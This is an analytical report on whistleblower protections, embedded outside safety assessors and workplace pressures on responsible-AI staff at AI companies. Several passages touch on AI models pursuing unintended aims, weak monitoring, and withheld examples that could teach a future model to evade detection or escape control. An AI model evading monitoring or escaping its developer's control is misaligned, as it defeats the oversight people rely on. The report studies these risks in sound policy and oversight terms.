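OpenAI publishes more than most of its competitors. It released a policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements, and revised it in January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists kinds of misconduct, including retaliation, and has a separate heading for AI safety concerns. Staff can report something even if they aren't sure it amounts to misconduct. Contractors have to go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. A contractor worried about a chatbot might therefore have to first tell a staffing agency that depends on OpenAI for business.

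When OpenAI (2026) announced the revision, it said the policy protects employees' rights to make "protected disclosures". That term usually means reports that the law already protects, so the value of the promise depends partly on which reports the law covers.

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the 2024 version, so it was partly judging changes it had asked for. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had also criticised the earlier policy. Reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. OpenAI could dismiss most employees at will, so anyone who spoke up risked losing large future payouts.

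Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to publish its full whistleblowing policy. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*, urged Anthropic to release the policy and match OpenAI's standard. Anthropic has since done so. AIWI's ratings of both companies' policies cover transparency, but not the quality of the protections or any past retaliation.

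Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety policy that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, had acknowledged in July that some earlier agreements were unclear on this point, and said the company would not enforce them against people with safety concerns. Under the promise, a clause could still forbid other criticism, such as of how Anthropic treats its staff. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers in May 2024.

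Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had published no whistleblowing policy by July 2025, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, which launched a campaign for companies to publish these policies. The Information reported that one company, which has not been publicly identified, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. That December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still found major gaps in governance, including whistleblowing policies, at xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Google and Meta have public codes of conduct that forbid retaliation, but these deal mainly with matters such as fraud and harassment.

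The scope of a whistleblowing policy matters as much as whether it is published. In a survey of AI companies, Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether their policies explicitly covered "credible safety concerns that may not violate specific policies". A policy that leaves out such concerns protects employees only if what they report breaks an existing rule.

### The case for confidentiality

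AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Companies also hold data that belongs to customers and partners, who would stop sharing it if employees could publish it.

Most employees of AI companies sign agreements that cover nearly everything non-public they learn at work. Such an agreement doesn't need to mention safety to stop a safety finding:

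- A researcher discovers that a dangerous ability appeared once a training run passed a certain size. The size is a trade secret, but without it other developers can't tell whether their next model will have the same problem.
- A tester finds a way around a model's safeguards. Publishing the method would help attackers. If the company treats the whole matter as secret, however, users don't learn that the safeguards fail.
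- A hospital's records show that a chatbot gave patients bad advice. The records belong to the hospital and its patients, so the developer's staff can't release them, even though a summary would identify nobody.

In each case the company could let staff publish the conclusion without revealing the secret. But that is the company's decision, and an employee who disagrees is still bound by a contract. US trade secret law makes an exception for someone who gives a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

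### What the law protects as of December 2026

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the largest AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers or violations of the act, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. It protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

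A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model would also have to contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

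Within those limits, SB 53 is fairly strong. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. This would help employees in disputes where the employer cites misconduct as the reason, as Google and OpenAI did in their best-known cases.

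Nathan Calvin objected to a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that would override significant parts of state law. Depending on its wording, such a law could weaken or replace California's protections. In an October 2026 reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better and wrote that it had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

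The EU's protection is broader in most respects. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and if they are punished and dispute it, the employer has to justify the punishment. They can also go public if an authority has failed to act in time, if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and it must concern a breach, though this includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without literally violating them.

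Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company doesn't retaliate against workers who tell authorities about systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

The United States has no equivalent federal law specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work last updated in February 2026, lists the bill as introduced but not enacted. The bill will expire if this Congress doesn't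 pass it by early January 2027.

### One finding under each set of rules

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco finds that her employer's chatbot recommends wrong medicine doses more often to people who write in dialect. Suppose also that her managers read the result and launch the chatbot on schedule, and that no US law forbids this.

| Rules | Whom she may tell | Do they cover her finding? |
|---|---|---|
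| A company policy like OpenAI's | Managers and internal reporting channels | Probably, as a safety concern, but the company decides what to do about it |
| SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who can investigate | Almost certainly not, because wrong doses harm people one at a time |
| California's general whistleblower law | A government agency, a manager or a colleague who can investigate | No, unless she reasonably suspects that the company broke a law |
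| EU directive and AI Act | An internal channel or an authority, and the public in some circumstances | Possibly, if ignoring the errors breaches the company's duty to reduce serious risks |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if it passes | A regulator, the US attorney general, Congress or a manager | Probably, if the danger is substantial and specific |

The EU directive would help her less than it would help a colleague in Dublin, because it works through the national laws of EU countries. She would have trouble enforcing those laws against an employer in California.

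If she had instead found that the model could break into hospital networks by itself, SB 53 would probably protect her, as long as her job included assessing such risks. An engineer on the advertising team who found the same thing would have to rely on the general law, which would protect them only if they suspected that the company had broken a law.

SB 53 gives people who work on catastrophic risk more protection than those who work on fairness. But fairness researchers have an advantage when a product breaks an existing discrimination law, for example by screening out job applicants by race, because the general whistleblower law then applies. Satrajit Chatterjee also alleged a breach of existing law at Google when he described exaggerated claims about a chip-design tool as fraud.

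None of the US rules in the table protects her if she takes the finding to a journalist or an outside research group. SB 53 has the same gap even for catastrophic risks, so it doesn't protect employees who tell nonprofit evaluators such as METR. Two of the three people OpenAI fired in October 2026 say the company objected to their contact with outside safety researchers. An employee has little legal protection for such contact unless the employer has authorised it, and even then the two may disagree about what the authorisation covered.

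### What outside assessors may publish

Companies have recently given some outsiders a contractual right to publish. Embedded assessors, for example, are outside evaluators who work inside a company under agreed rules on access and publishing. They don't depend on the company for a salary or promotion, so they can report some things that staff can't.

The rules used to be much tighter. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers about outside testing, OpenAI said that results of tests done before a model's release were under a non-disclosure agreement or needed its approval. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing before releasing the model in question.

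In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR may publish its conclusions, and Anthropic has no veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). But the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

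OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo published its terms in some detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as did Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

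| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may remove | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Information from talks with staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
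| What the assessor may tell readers | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether conclusions depended on it | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

The ban on removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable directly guards against selective suppression. It won't settle every case, since embarrassing results often rest on confidential evidence. The right to tell readers about redactions is probably more useful in practice, because a company that redacts heavily will at least look as if it has something to hide.

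*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rule on staff conversations. The rule has an obvious justification, since an employee may be wrong or may be repeating gossip. But under this rule, a safety researcher who warns Apollo can't count on the warning reaching the public, because OpenAI could decline to confirm it and Apollo might have no other proof. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's overseers should at least see the material withheld from the public.

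In September, Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that, and Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz still welcomed the programme because OpenAI was not being forced to run it. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions. The public knows about this only because Apollo had insisted on the right to discuss the pilot's limits.

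### How withheld evidence changes a conclusion

Anthropic writes risk reports to explain why it considers the danger from its models low. METR has read fuller versions of these reports than the public gets, so its reviews offer a rare chance to compare what a company published with what it knew.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The three METR researchers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think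 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reader of the public version could also have concluded that the risk was low, but trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake would become more serious as models improved, because safety would then depend on monitoring instead of the models' limited ability.

Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, which could teach an attacker, or a future model, how to avoid detection. METR still published the conclusion without them, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR reported only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. METR (2026) had also been critical in an earlier review, in May. It agreed that an Anthropic model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the company's report didn't establish this.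 For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". These reviews are good evidence that Anthropic tolerates outside criticism of its methods, even when it has the power to stop it.

A third review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

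The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, and the private version also said that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public statement left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. Confidentiality doesn't explain this omission well, because "about two" would have given competitors hardly any more information than "not yet two".

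Some researchers would rather not rely on assessors' word at all. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to check a company against. If so, other researchers need to see the evidence itself, not just a trusted reviewer's verdict, to develop a standard.

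### Late and missing safety reports

In 2023 Google and other developers also promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models, including the safety tests they had done. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without such a report. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, and that Google had already tested the model's safety and would publish a model card when the model became generally available.

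Google published a six-page model card on 16 April. Paying subscribers had been able to use the model since the first day, and free users since soon afterwards, but the card was early by Google's own standard because the company didn't declare the model generally available until June. Outside experts told TechCrunch that the card was sparse and didn't mention the framework Google uses to test for severe dangers. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking international commitments on transparency. The company told TIME that it was keeping those commitments, and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

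Other developers have left similar gaps. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July but didn't publish its model card until August.

These delays are only indirect evidence of discouragement. No tester at Google complained in public that the company was withholding a result, and a team in a hurry may write the paperwork last. But a report that arrives after the launch can't affect anyone's decision to start using the model, and staff who see this may reasonably conclude that their findings are not essential to a launch.

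Voluntary promises have weakened since then. The world's largest AI companies had diluted key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which summarised that summer's edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The highest grade in the index was Anthropic's C+. California law now fills part of the gap. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, though the summary needn't cover fairness testing. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. An "experimental" label would probably not excuse a delay like Google's in 2025, because the exception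 for development and testing is hard to apply to a product that ordinary subscribers use.

### Instructions from the US government

Pressure on responsible AI work can also come from outside the companies. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST, the US standards laboratory, had sent a revised research agreement to partners of the US AI Safety Institute, including companies and universities. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners, and asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". In the earlier agreement, NIST had encouraged work on finding and fixing models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth.

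The change followed an executive order that President Trump had signed in January, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The administration believed that earlier fairness work had introduced a political slant. A government is entitled to set research priorities, and political bias in language models is a legitimate research subject. But the agreement greatly narrowed the official interest in bias, so that researchers were still encouraged to measure political slant but no longer to measure racial discrimination.

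This evidence is clearer than most of what we have about companies, because WIRED could compare the old and new wording. It shows what the government asked for, but not whether anyone dropped a project because of it. The agreement didn't forbid fairness research, and partners could still do it with their own money. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan then recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. Many companies use that guidance voluntarily, and their fairness staff could cite it when they asked managers for time and money.

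## Interviews and surveys of the people who do the work

Company rules and public disputes don't show how often managers refuse staff the time and money they ask for, so researchers have asked the staff themselves, usually a couple of dozen at a time. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 of these studies, published up to August 2025.

### What 161 studies found

The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew. They searched four computer science databases and several in other fields, then followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies that had collected evidence from people in industry about responsible AI, and left out papers that only tested software or covered only academics, public-sector developers or crowdworkers. The earliest two studies date from 2019, and by 2024 researchers were publishing 49 a year.

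All nine reviewers had written studies that qualified for the review, so they were partly assessing their own work. Five list Microsoft as their affiliation. Technology companies generally approve their scientists' papers before publication, so Microsoft may well have had a say in this one. The review is unflattering to the industry, but a company can approve that more easily than criticism of itself.

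Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys. Only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good for explaining how discouragement happens but bad for measuring how common it is.

The most common complaint, mentioned in more than 120 of the studies, was that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Participants described understaffed teams and leaders who resisted fixes that would cost money or delay a launch. Startups seemed to do worse than large companies, since many were struggling to survive and had no dedicated staff.

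The three-quarters figure is a share of studies, not of companies. It includes papers where low priority was the main finding and papers where only a few participants mentioned it. Most studies don't name the employers, so a few large companies could account for many of the interviews. Still, separate research teams kept hearing this complaint from 2019 to 2025, so it probably doesn't come from only a handful of bad managers.

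The reviewers also count more than 120 studies in which people had responsible AI tasks but lacked the expertise to do them. Some practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded sex, which doesn't work if other data reveal it. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant. So when a company launches a biased product, its staff may have had permission to test for bias but not known how. Employers share the blame because they decide how much training to pay for.

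There is also good evidence of progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, fairness testing typically happened after a public incident or because one employee cared about it. Some employers told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. Studies since 2023 describe established testing procedures and dedicated posts for engineers, designers and policy analysts. Some developers now test for fairness out of habit. Documentation now counts towards some people's performance targets, which would have been very unusual in 2019.

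In one of the reviewed studies, Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same 26 again in 2023. They thought that companies had come to treat AI ethics as more important. A change in who took part can't explain the difference, although people who had given up on the field might have answered less positively.

A company can make progress on responsible AI and still give it low priority. Hiring its first two fairness engineers is an improvement, but if it also hires 50 people to build models that year, the fairness engineers will have less time to check each model. Studies from 2024 and 2025 report both new responsible AI jobs and large gaps in staffing.

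Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applicants, rather than the models behind chatbots. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Their review is therefore much better evidence about product staff at ordinary technology companies than about safety teams at the leading AI developers.

### From product targets to burnout

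The interview studies mostly attribute the low priority of responsible AI work to ordinary management, starting with the goals a company sets. Many companies give their teams a few main targets, called "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or the number of monthly users. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because the workers usually had no authority to require a change and had to win over colleagues one at a time.

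Those colleagues were mostly friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money and were judged by their superiors on launches. One interviewee said nobody was antagonistic and "there was more just this pressure to get this thing out". Another was advised early on that everything would change if the chief executive made fairness one of the North Star metrics.

Without such a target, a fairness team has to justify its work in terms of the company's existing targets, which can be nearly impossible. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that harm from the platform would cost more than reducing engagement. He never saw such proof while he worked there, and the company's default was to carry on as before.

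The next problem is that engineers can get little credit for preventing harm. Suppose an engineer spends two weeks of a 12-week quarter testing a speech recognition system, finds that it mishears older people and fixes it before any customer encounters the fault. No one complains, so at the engineer's performance review the manager sees ten weeks of new features and little sign of what the testing achieved. A colleague who built features for all 12 weeks has more to show, even if the engineer saved the company more money.

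For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Most interviewees said their companies lacked measures that captured the effect of their work. They had to describe it in terms of clicks, new users or customers lost, or argue that fixing a fault before launch was cheaper than fixing it afterwards. Performance reviews often ignored the work.

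If responsible AI work earns no credit, people have to do it in time meant for other work. Eleven of the 26 people were volunteering outside their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models it was about to release. These findings predate most of the professionalisation that Deng and colleagues describe, so the proportion of volunteers may well be lower now.

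Volunteering was still common in 2022, when Varanasi and Goyal interviewed 23 practitioners at 10 organisations for *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023). Eight described responsible AI work that had started among junior staff, whom one manager called "responsible innovation vigilantes". A product manager at an energy company took on the subject because nobody else would. Colleagues tended to see such work as administrative. The volunteers did it at the expense of their own jobs, and two eventually gave it up.

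Official staff also depend on other teams' resources. If a dataset is faulty, they may need to persuade a product team to pay for a new one out of its project budget. Ali and colleagues found that product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when a major change would threaten the launch date. Frequent reorganisations made it harder to persuade teams. The intern mentioned above had three bosses in three months. An engineer with a new boss can usually keep working on the same code, but someone whose influence depends on personal relationships has to build new ones.

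Deng and colleagues found that studies widely attributed burnout to understaffing, as practitioners took on tasks well beyond their formal roles. Companies often have only one responsible AI team, so someone who gets on badly with its manager can't transfer to another team and keep doing the same kind of work. One of Ali's interviewees left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, after realising that he would have to be the whistleblower, without any protection, if a serious problem surfaced around a launch.

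Rakova and colleagues noticed signs of stress during their interviews, and some interviewees had left their organisations within about a year. They don't say how many left or why, and technology workers change jobs often. The review has more direct evidence, from several studies in which practitioners said colleagues had avoided responsible AI work and chosen projects with more resources. The problem can reinforce itself, because when experienced people leave, the remaining team does weaker work and managers have less reason to listen to it or fund it.

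Nobody in this process has to dislike a finding. Each manager can sincerely support fairness and still approve the next launch on schedule.

### What persuades managers

In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked when companies do prioritize responsible AI work. Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 16 practitioners at 13 companies in industries including finance, healthcare and entertainment. All the interviewees had some influence over priorities or knew how their companies set them.

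All of Wang's interviewees mentioned fear of bad publicity, and several kept lists of other companies' failures to show their managers. In earlier interviews by Rakova and colleagues, interviewees said staff had asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out. Nearly all of Wang's interviewees also mentioned the law, and most mentioned customers.

Seven of the 16 interviewees said that news of companies mistreating or closing their responsible AI teams had motivated other companies to set themselves apart. So a dismissal may frighten staff at one company but help their counterparts at a competitor ask for money. We can't tell from interviews which effect is larger.

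Fear of embarrassment is an unreliable motive for responsible AI work. It pushes companies more to address harms that outsiders can detect, such as a face recognition system that fails for Black users, than harms that can be found only in the company's own data. It can also make companies secretive. One interviewee's employer worked on responsible AI but was afraid to talk about it or do anything visible, in case journalists criticised the attempt.

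Legal pressure had mixed effects as well. Several interviewees said that rules against collecting data on race or gender made discrimination hard to measure. Some companies did more than the law required because they expected stricter rules, while others held back because future rules might conflict with what they built.

Staff adapt their language to what managers want to hear. One of Ali's interviewees very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Scientists in Kempner's survey similarly removed "red flag" words from grant applications, although good salespeople also adapt their language this way. It becomes a problem when the right advice can't be presented as a way to improve the product. Several of Ali's interviewees had dealt with features where the solution was not to use AI at all.

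One of Wang's interviewees described the compromise: "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." A team that works like this probably gets more of its advice accepted. But if it stops proposing changes that managers would reject, its success rate will overstate how much freedom it has.

### Researchers who publish from inside companies

Most of these interviewees worked on products. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, instead interviewed 25 researchers whose main output is research papers. The interviews took place between June and August 2023 and covered 12 technology companies, ten of which had at least 25,000 employees. Two participants had moved to universities after long periods in company laboratories, and the others still worked in industry. The participants' fields ranged from computer graphics to computational biology, and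 only a few specialised in responsible AI.

Each hour-long session began with an interview about whether and how participants considered the harm their research might do. Participants then helped design a form for assessing such harm. The interviewers found participants through personal contacts, internal email lists and recommendations, and gave each a $50 gift card. Two of the three authors worked at Microsoft Research, and the third was an intern there.

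Many participants said they were reluctant to discuss possible harms because their companies emphasised the benefits of innovation. One researcher felt "peer pressure to always signal" that their research agenda fitted the company's mission, and thought colleagues were too optimistic about their own work. Another, who worked on virtual and augmented reality, said earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged them and their colleagues from telling managers about potential harms.

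This second account is a good example of a chilling effect on people who only watched the layoffs. The layoffs had hit ethics researchers, and this participant worked in a different field. But the paper illustrates the effect with this one participant and doesn't report how many others felt the same. The account also concerns conversations with managers, not withdrawn papers.

Junior researchers were especially cautious. One was working on software that swaps faces in images and worried about misuse, particularly by people under 18, but said nothing: "I don't want to be a buzz killer". The manager hadn't forbidden the subject and might have welcomed the warning. New employees often hesitate to tell an enthusiastic manager about any kind of problem, so this researcher might also have kept quiet about a technical flaw.

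Those who did speak up often had little effect. A research group wrote guidelines for using face recognition, but a development team building an internal tool ignored them. In another case, researchers published a paper on the limitations of their image description models, but the product team had already built the models into new features to meet a quarterly goal. One participant said non-disclosure agreements between teams at the same company kept researchers from learning whether a product would use their work.

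Participants' own beliefs were also an obstacle. All but two participants confused the effects of research on society with the ethics of carrying it out, such as protecting volunteers' privacy. Some thought their work was too theoretical to hurt anyone. Others thought product teams, lawyers or the government would deal with any harm. Researchers with these beliefs may leave harms out of a paper without feeling any pressure from the company, and a better form or some training could help.

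Researchers designed a form and had 15 research interns at a large American technology company use it for a week. Afterwards, 12 said it had convinced them, or convinced them further, that they should consider the possible harm of their work. Seven disagreed that it had helped them overcome practical obstacles, and interviews suggested this was because they hadn't noticed any. Interns have less experience of company pressure than permanent staff, so this isn't strong evidence that the pressure is rare. The study also had no comparison group without the form.

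Industry researchers share some worries with academics, such as whether reviewers will penalise a paper that dwells on the harms its research could cause. But industry researchers could also lose their jobs if they annoy their employers.

### What surveys add

Surveys can reach more people than interviews, but they support a claim only if their questions measure it. Ali and colleagues report that 80% of the algorithm auditors surveyed by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini had made recommendations that the audited organisation didn't carry out. An auditor who made 50 recommendations and saw 49 of them adopted would be in that 80%, so the share of recommendations that organisations reject would be more informative, especially alongside the same figure for financial or security audits.

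For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers to describe their own ethical concerns instead of choosing from a list. They collected 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 people, across five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether an entire industry should exist. Engineers often lacked the power to resolve them, partly because of their employers' incentives and because they couldn't risk losing their jobs. The study is useful because it covers ordinary engineers, including some outside large technology companies. But it isn't limited to AI, and a survey of 115 volunteers can't measure what proportion of engineers have such concerns.

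Jacques Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, and Deng and colleagues cite the result as evidence that companies struggle to put responsible AI guidelines into practice. Executives have little reason to exaggerate this failure, so the finding supports what staff say. But the explanation is less sinister than the ones some staff give. Published guidelines often don't correspond to particular stages of building a model, so even a willing manager may not know how to apply them.

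In another comparison, practitioners surveyed in 2024 were more likely to consider fairness important than those surveyed in 2019. The samples differed, and the question was about opinions. Engineers who consider fairness important may still have no time to test for it.

Some figures on retaliation come from outside AI. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) covers 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Reporting wrongdoing harmed career prospects in 43% to 57% of the cases, and four whistleblowers received death threats. Only 13% had reported anonymously.

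These case studies don't show that an AI researcher who raises a concern has about a 50% chance of damaging their career. Like press reports, they leave out the employee whose manager thanks them and fixes the fault. Most of the whistleblowers were also reporting serious wrongdoing, often eventually to outsiders, which is a much bigger step than telling a manager that a model is biased.

A survey of retaliation at AI companies would have to ask about specific events as well as how employees feel. Answers to "Do you feel able to speak up?" are hard to interpret. It would be better to ask whether, in the past year, anyone had asked the employee to remove or soften an accurate result, and whether that result was good or bad for the company. Product engineers should get the same questions so that their answers can be compared with those of safety staff.

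The response rate matters a great deal. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees answer a survey, and 60 of those 300, or 20%, report pressure. If none of the other 700 had experienced pressure, the true figure would be 6%, and if all of them had, it would be 76%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't rule them out.

### Who takes part and who stays away

This problem is worse in the interview studies, because researchers chose participants for their experience and often found them through friends and colleagues.

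| Study | People interviewed | How the researchers found them | Who was likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 at 19 organisations | Contacts and their recommendations | People who only did research |
| Varanasi and Goyal | 23 at 10 organisations | A recruitment agency | Staff who paid no attention to responsible AI |
| Ali and colleagues | 25, mostly current or former responsible AI staff | Direct messages and recommendations | People whose contracts or lawyers discouraged them from talking |
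| Wang and colleagues | 16 at 13 companies | Personal networks, social media and recommendations | Staff with no view of how managers set priorities |
| Deng, Barocas and Vaughan | 25 at 12 companies | Contacts, email lists and recommendations | Industry researchers who don't publish |

These methods could make companies look worse than they are. People with a grievance have more reason to spend an hour talking about barriers at work, and they may recommend friends who share it. Responsible AI staff also have an interest in saying that their teams need more people, as staff in most departments probably would. Former employees can speak more freely, but they may remember a job they left as worse than it was, or judge it by its last few months.

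The methods could also make companies look better than they are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many refused, citing reasons that included non-disclosure agreements and advice from company lawyers. Some of them may have had the most serious stories. Of the 25 who agreed, four declined to be recorded, and others worried that readers would identify them. Researchers at a company where nobody dares to talk would not appear in the results.

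*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on outside checks of AI companies, gives further reasons why employees might hold back, but it does not measure whether they do. All employees benefit from a release or a rise in the company's value, and some research suggests that groups behave less honestly when they share a reward. Employees may also worry that what they say will be used as evidence of negligence in a lawsuit. The paper recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow.

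Four of Ali's 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, which is a useful check. The team also describes a conversation with a director who said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because ethical problems rarely surfaced at such a well-managed company. Academics had criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The director may have been defending his employer, or he may never have looked for such problems.

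### Neglect, suppression and the shortage of experiments

The director's attitude is a form of neglect. A neglectful company doesn't give the work enough time, money or attention, regardless of what it might find. Suppression means someone blocks, changes or punishes work because of what it found or might find. Both discourage the work, but they need different remedies. More staff and better performance targets would reduce neglect, while an employee facing suppression needs protection and a way to publish.

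The interviews contain far more evidence of neglect than of suppression. Wang and colleagues write that "companies are rarely against RAI" (responsible AI), and that it usually loses out to competing interests. Neglect on this scale can do as much damage as suppression, because problems are missed when nobody has time to test for them. But neglect is weak evidence that companies single out responsible AI. Staff who maintain old software or make products accessible to disabled people may have just as much trouble getting time and credit, and these studies don't compare them with responsible AI staff.

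Some accounts are closer to suppression. Many of Rakova's interviewees said people at their organisations could treat responsible AI as a "taboo topic". Many of Ali's cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as evidence of the risk to people from marginalised backgrounds. These accounts don't show that managers blocked a particular result, and the people who mentioned Gebru were still willing to discuss their work with an outsider. But together with the layoffs that silenced the virtual reality researcher, they make it plausible that a few well-known cases influence behaviour at other companies.

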